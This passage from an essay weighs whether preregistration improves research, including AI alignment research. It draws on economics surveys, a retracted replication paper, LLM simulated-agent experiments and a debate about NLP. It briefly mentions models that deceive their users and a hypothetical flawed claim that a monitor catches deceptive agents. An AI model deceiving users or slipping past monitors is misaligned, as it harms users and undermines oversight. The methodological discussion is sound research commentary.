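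Much of the benefit of registered reports may therefore come from the journal's promise to publish whatever the result. That promise keeps null results from going unpublished and gives authors little reason to hunt for significant ones. An alignment researcher who posts a plan on OSF and later uploads a preprint gets no such promise. She can still publish a null result, but she may expect a significant one to get more attention.

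A null result isn't automatically more trustworthy, either. A badly written benchmark or an unreliable judge can hide a real effect, and a registered report that missed an effect this way would still count as a null result in these comparisons.

The detail of the plan seems to matter a great deal. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. Studies of this kind look for a suspicious number of results just past the significance threshold, which p-hacking tends to produce. According to Pick and colleagues, the preregistered trials avoided p-hacking only when they had a specific analysis plan, rather than just a registry entry that said little about the analysis.

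*Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 519 researchers, 86% of whom had preregistered at least one project. The economists surveyed considered significant results more credible if they came from preregistered tests, but the survey can't show whether such results are more reliable. About 70% said they check the plan at least some of the time when they review a paper, so some of this trust may rest on plans that no reviewer has read.

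### Careful authors or a useful practice

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so the differences may partly reflect who chooses to do it. Suppose careful researchers report null results in 50% of their papers and other researchers in 20%, whether or not they preregister. If careful researchers write 80% of the preregistered papers and 20% of the rest, null results will appear in 44% of preregistered papers and 26% of the rest. This gap of 18 points is as large as the one Toth and colleagues found, even though preregistration has no effect in this example.

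The choice of topic can also make registered reports seem to cause null results. A researcher who doubts a famous finding may choose a registered report so that nobody can accuse her of fixing the outcome. If her doubts are justified, she would have got a null result without one too. However, the economists in Imai and colleagues' survey named journal requirements as one of their main reasons for preregistering. As more journals require it, careful authors should make up a smaller share of those who preregister, and comparisons between preregistered and other studies will depend less on who volunteers.

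Replication would be better evidence than the number of null results, but the best-known paper that tried to provide it was retracted. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, 2023) covered 16 new findings from four laboratories that used preregistration, large samples and open materials, and reported that about 86% of the replications succeeded. In a 2015 project that Vaccaro describes, only 36% of replications of published psychology studies gave a significant result, compared with 97% of the original studies.

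*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. Among other concerns, the journal cited false statements that the analyses behind the main claim were preregistered, and measures and analyses that the authors chose with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed that they had wrongly described the overall project as preregistered, but disputed the other criticisms. The retraction doesn't prove that the individual findings were false. But the project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so the 86% figure could not have shown how much preregistration contributed, even if nobody had disputed it.

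There is even less evidence about preregistration when researchers have already seen the data. Brodeur and colleagues studied trials and Imai and colleagues studied experiments, where researchers normally collect new data. None of the comparisons in the table, as Pick and colleagues describe them, separates reanalyses of known data from other studies.

Preregistration probably helps less when the data are already known. Detailed plans presumably helped in economics because they fixed researchers' choices before the results could influence them, and a plan written after seeing the results can't do that.

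AI agents would make it fairly easy to test whether preregistration reduces false positives. Researchers could give agents many data sets with no real effect and randomly assign each agent to one of three groups. The first group would write a plan before opening the data, the second would write one after reading a summary of the results, and the third would write no plan. Comparing the groups' false positive rates would show how much a plan helps and how much of that benefit remains when the agent has already seen a summary of the results. The experiment wouldn't show how people behave, but agents already do some of this kind of research.

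Some reformers wouldn't wait for such evidence. Munger, a critic of the reform movement, cites a blog post in which Lakens says he doesn't expect evidence to convince him that scientific reform is improving science, and that this isn't a problem. The argument from severity does hold without such evidence when the data are new, because a test fixed in advance has a known error rate.

### Cheap experiments and open code

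Some researchers think preregistration is a poor fit for AI research. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) uses language models in place of people in economics experiments. Its original version argues that registries work for traditional experiments because each one has a substantial fixed cost, but that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". The paper argues instead for experiments that anyone can rerun at the push of a button.

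Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when analyses are easy to run, because that ease encourages researchers to search for results. She compares this with systematic reviews, where researchers can also reanalyse existing papers with little effort. Reviewers of medical evidence now widely endorse registering those reviews, because authors have so much freedom to choose which studies and outcomes to include. Her comparison applies even better to saved model outputs, which also exist before the study begins.

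Horton and colleagues' own results show why rerunning an experiment is useful. In the original version, GPT-3 played people with different political views and judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The simulated conservatives called every increase unfair, while the moderates and libertarians accepted the smaller ones. The revised paper repeats the experiment with GPT-4 and 100 responses for each combination of politics and price. In that version, the simulated conservatives and libertarians were more accepting than those on the left. A researcher could easily have used the first pattern to explain how conservatives think about markets, but an inexpensive rerun showed that the pattern didn't hold for a newer model. It is unclear whether the first result was noise or a real feature of GPT-3.

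In the 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues compare repeated prompt changes to p-hacking. As remedies, they suggest publishing all the code and testing many rewordings that the researchers only partly control. They translated the shovel question into ten languages, then had GPT-4 write ten similar scenarios and another ten designed to get different answers. Testing many rewordings makes it harder to pick a convenient prompt, though researchers still choose which set of rewordings to report. Horton and colleagues also have a financial interest in the company behind the software they recommend for such work.

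Open code doesn't show the abandoned versions, and, as Vaccaro points out, it leaves the checking to other people. Reviewers with a deadline are unlikely to spend their own money testing alternative prompts. But when the saved outputs are also public, a sceptic can run the other 23 specifications at little cost. For a reanalysis of known data, this is probably better protection than a late preregistration, provided somebody does it. The authors can make sure of that by running a multiverse analysis themselves.

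### Whether exploration and speed would suffer

Much work on language models has no hypothesis to begin with. Søgaard and colleagues set out the debate as a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doesn't. Socart's example is an early study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, which found that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. He doubts the researchers could have known beforehand which similarities would matter. He fears if reviewers reward preregistered work, supervisors will steer students away from studies like this. Many of the economists in Imai and colleagues' survey also expected preregistration to reduce creativity.

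Zeny answers that exploratory work wouldn't need a plan. Vaccaro agrees, and thinks that labelling a surprising result as exploratory protects it, because a later preregistered test can then make it far more convincing. This is a fair answer as long as reviewers accept papers labelled exploratory. If they don't, researchers will be tempted to write a plan to fit a result they already have.

Socart also thinks that flexibility can prevent worse behaviour. Two researchers, Ann and Bob, expect one training technique to beat its rivals, but both find that another does better on three data sets. Ann publishes that result and pretends she predicted it. Bob keeps looking until he has three data sets on which his favourite wins. Ann's paper is more useful than Bob's, and Socart would tolerate her pretence. Zeny would let Ann publish the same result as exploratory, so that she could share the useful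 finding without pretending she had predicted it.

Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread* raises a different worry, that treating the plan as a gold standard may discourage a researcher from looking for reasons to doubt her own analysis, as a good scientist does, including reasons she didn't think of beforehand. Suppose the registered judge gives a clear result, and the researcher then notices that the judge gives polite refusals and polite compliance the same rating. She should investigate, even though this wasn't in the plan, and report her doubts alongside the registered result.

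One of Socart's objections is that if researchers have to register before anyone collects the data, each data set can support only one preregistered study. Few language technology papers introduce new data, so preregistration would then be useless for most of them. Zeny replies that an incentive to create new test data would be welcome, because the field overfits to its benchmarks. Both overlook the option of testing a new model on the old questions.

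Socart also points out that positive results are easier to establish than negative ones. A researcher can show that a technique sometimes helps by finding one setting where it does, but would have to try every setting to show that it never helps. Researchers can avoid this problem by preregistering a narrower question, such as whether the technique improves accuracy by at least two points in three named models. In safety research, the reassuring result is often the harder one to establish, because a single transcript can show that a model sometimes deceives its users, but no number of honest transcripts can show that it never does.

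The time registered reports take is a more practical obstacle. In a 2021 column, Gundersen found that 18 of the 20 leading AI journals encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. Most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no time to approve a plan and then run the study. Gundersen also admits that researchers with a new idea want to publish before someone else does. He still concludes that he can't make a case against registered reports for experiments that test a hypothesis, and suggests that journals offer them. Plain preregistration avoids the delay because researchers don't have to wait for reviewers to approve the plan.

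Statisticians who compare methods on shared data sets work much as many AI researchers do. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* recommends that these statisticians write protocols for their studies and preregister them, especially studies with confirmatory parts.

Søgaard and colleagues would limit preregistration to research where a mistake could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical decision tools. They argue that in most other language research, a false positive wastes some computing time and other researchers soon correct it. Alignment research includes both kinds. A false claim about which greeting a model prefers does little damage, but a company could release a dangerous model because it believed a false claim that a monitor catches deceptive agents. Their proposal would require reviewers to approve the plan for such a study before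 the research began. A team that has already seen how the monitor scored on a public benchmark would need new transcripts to meet that standard.
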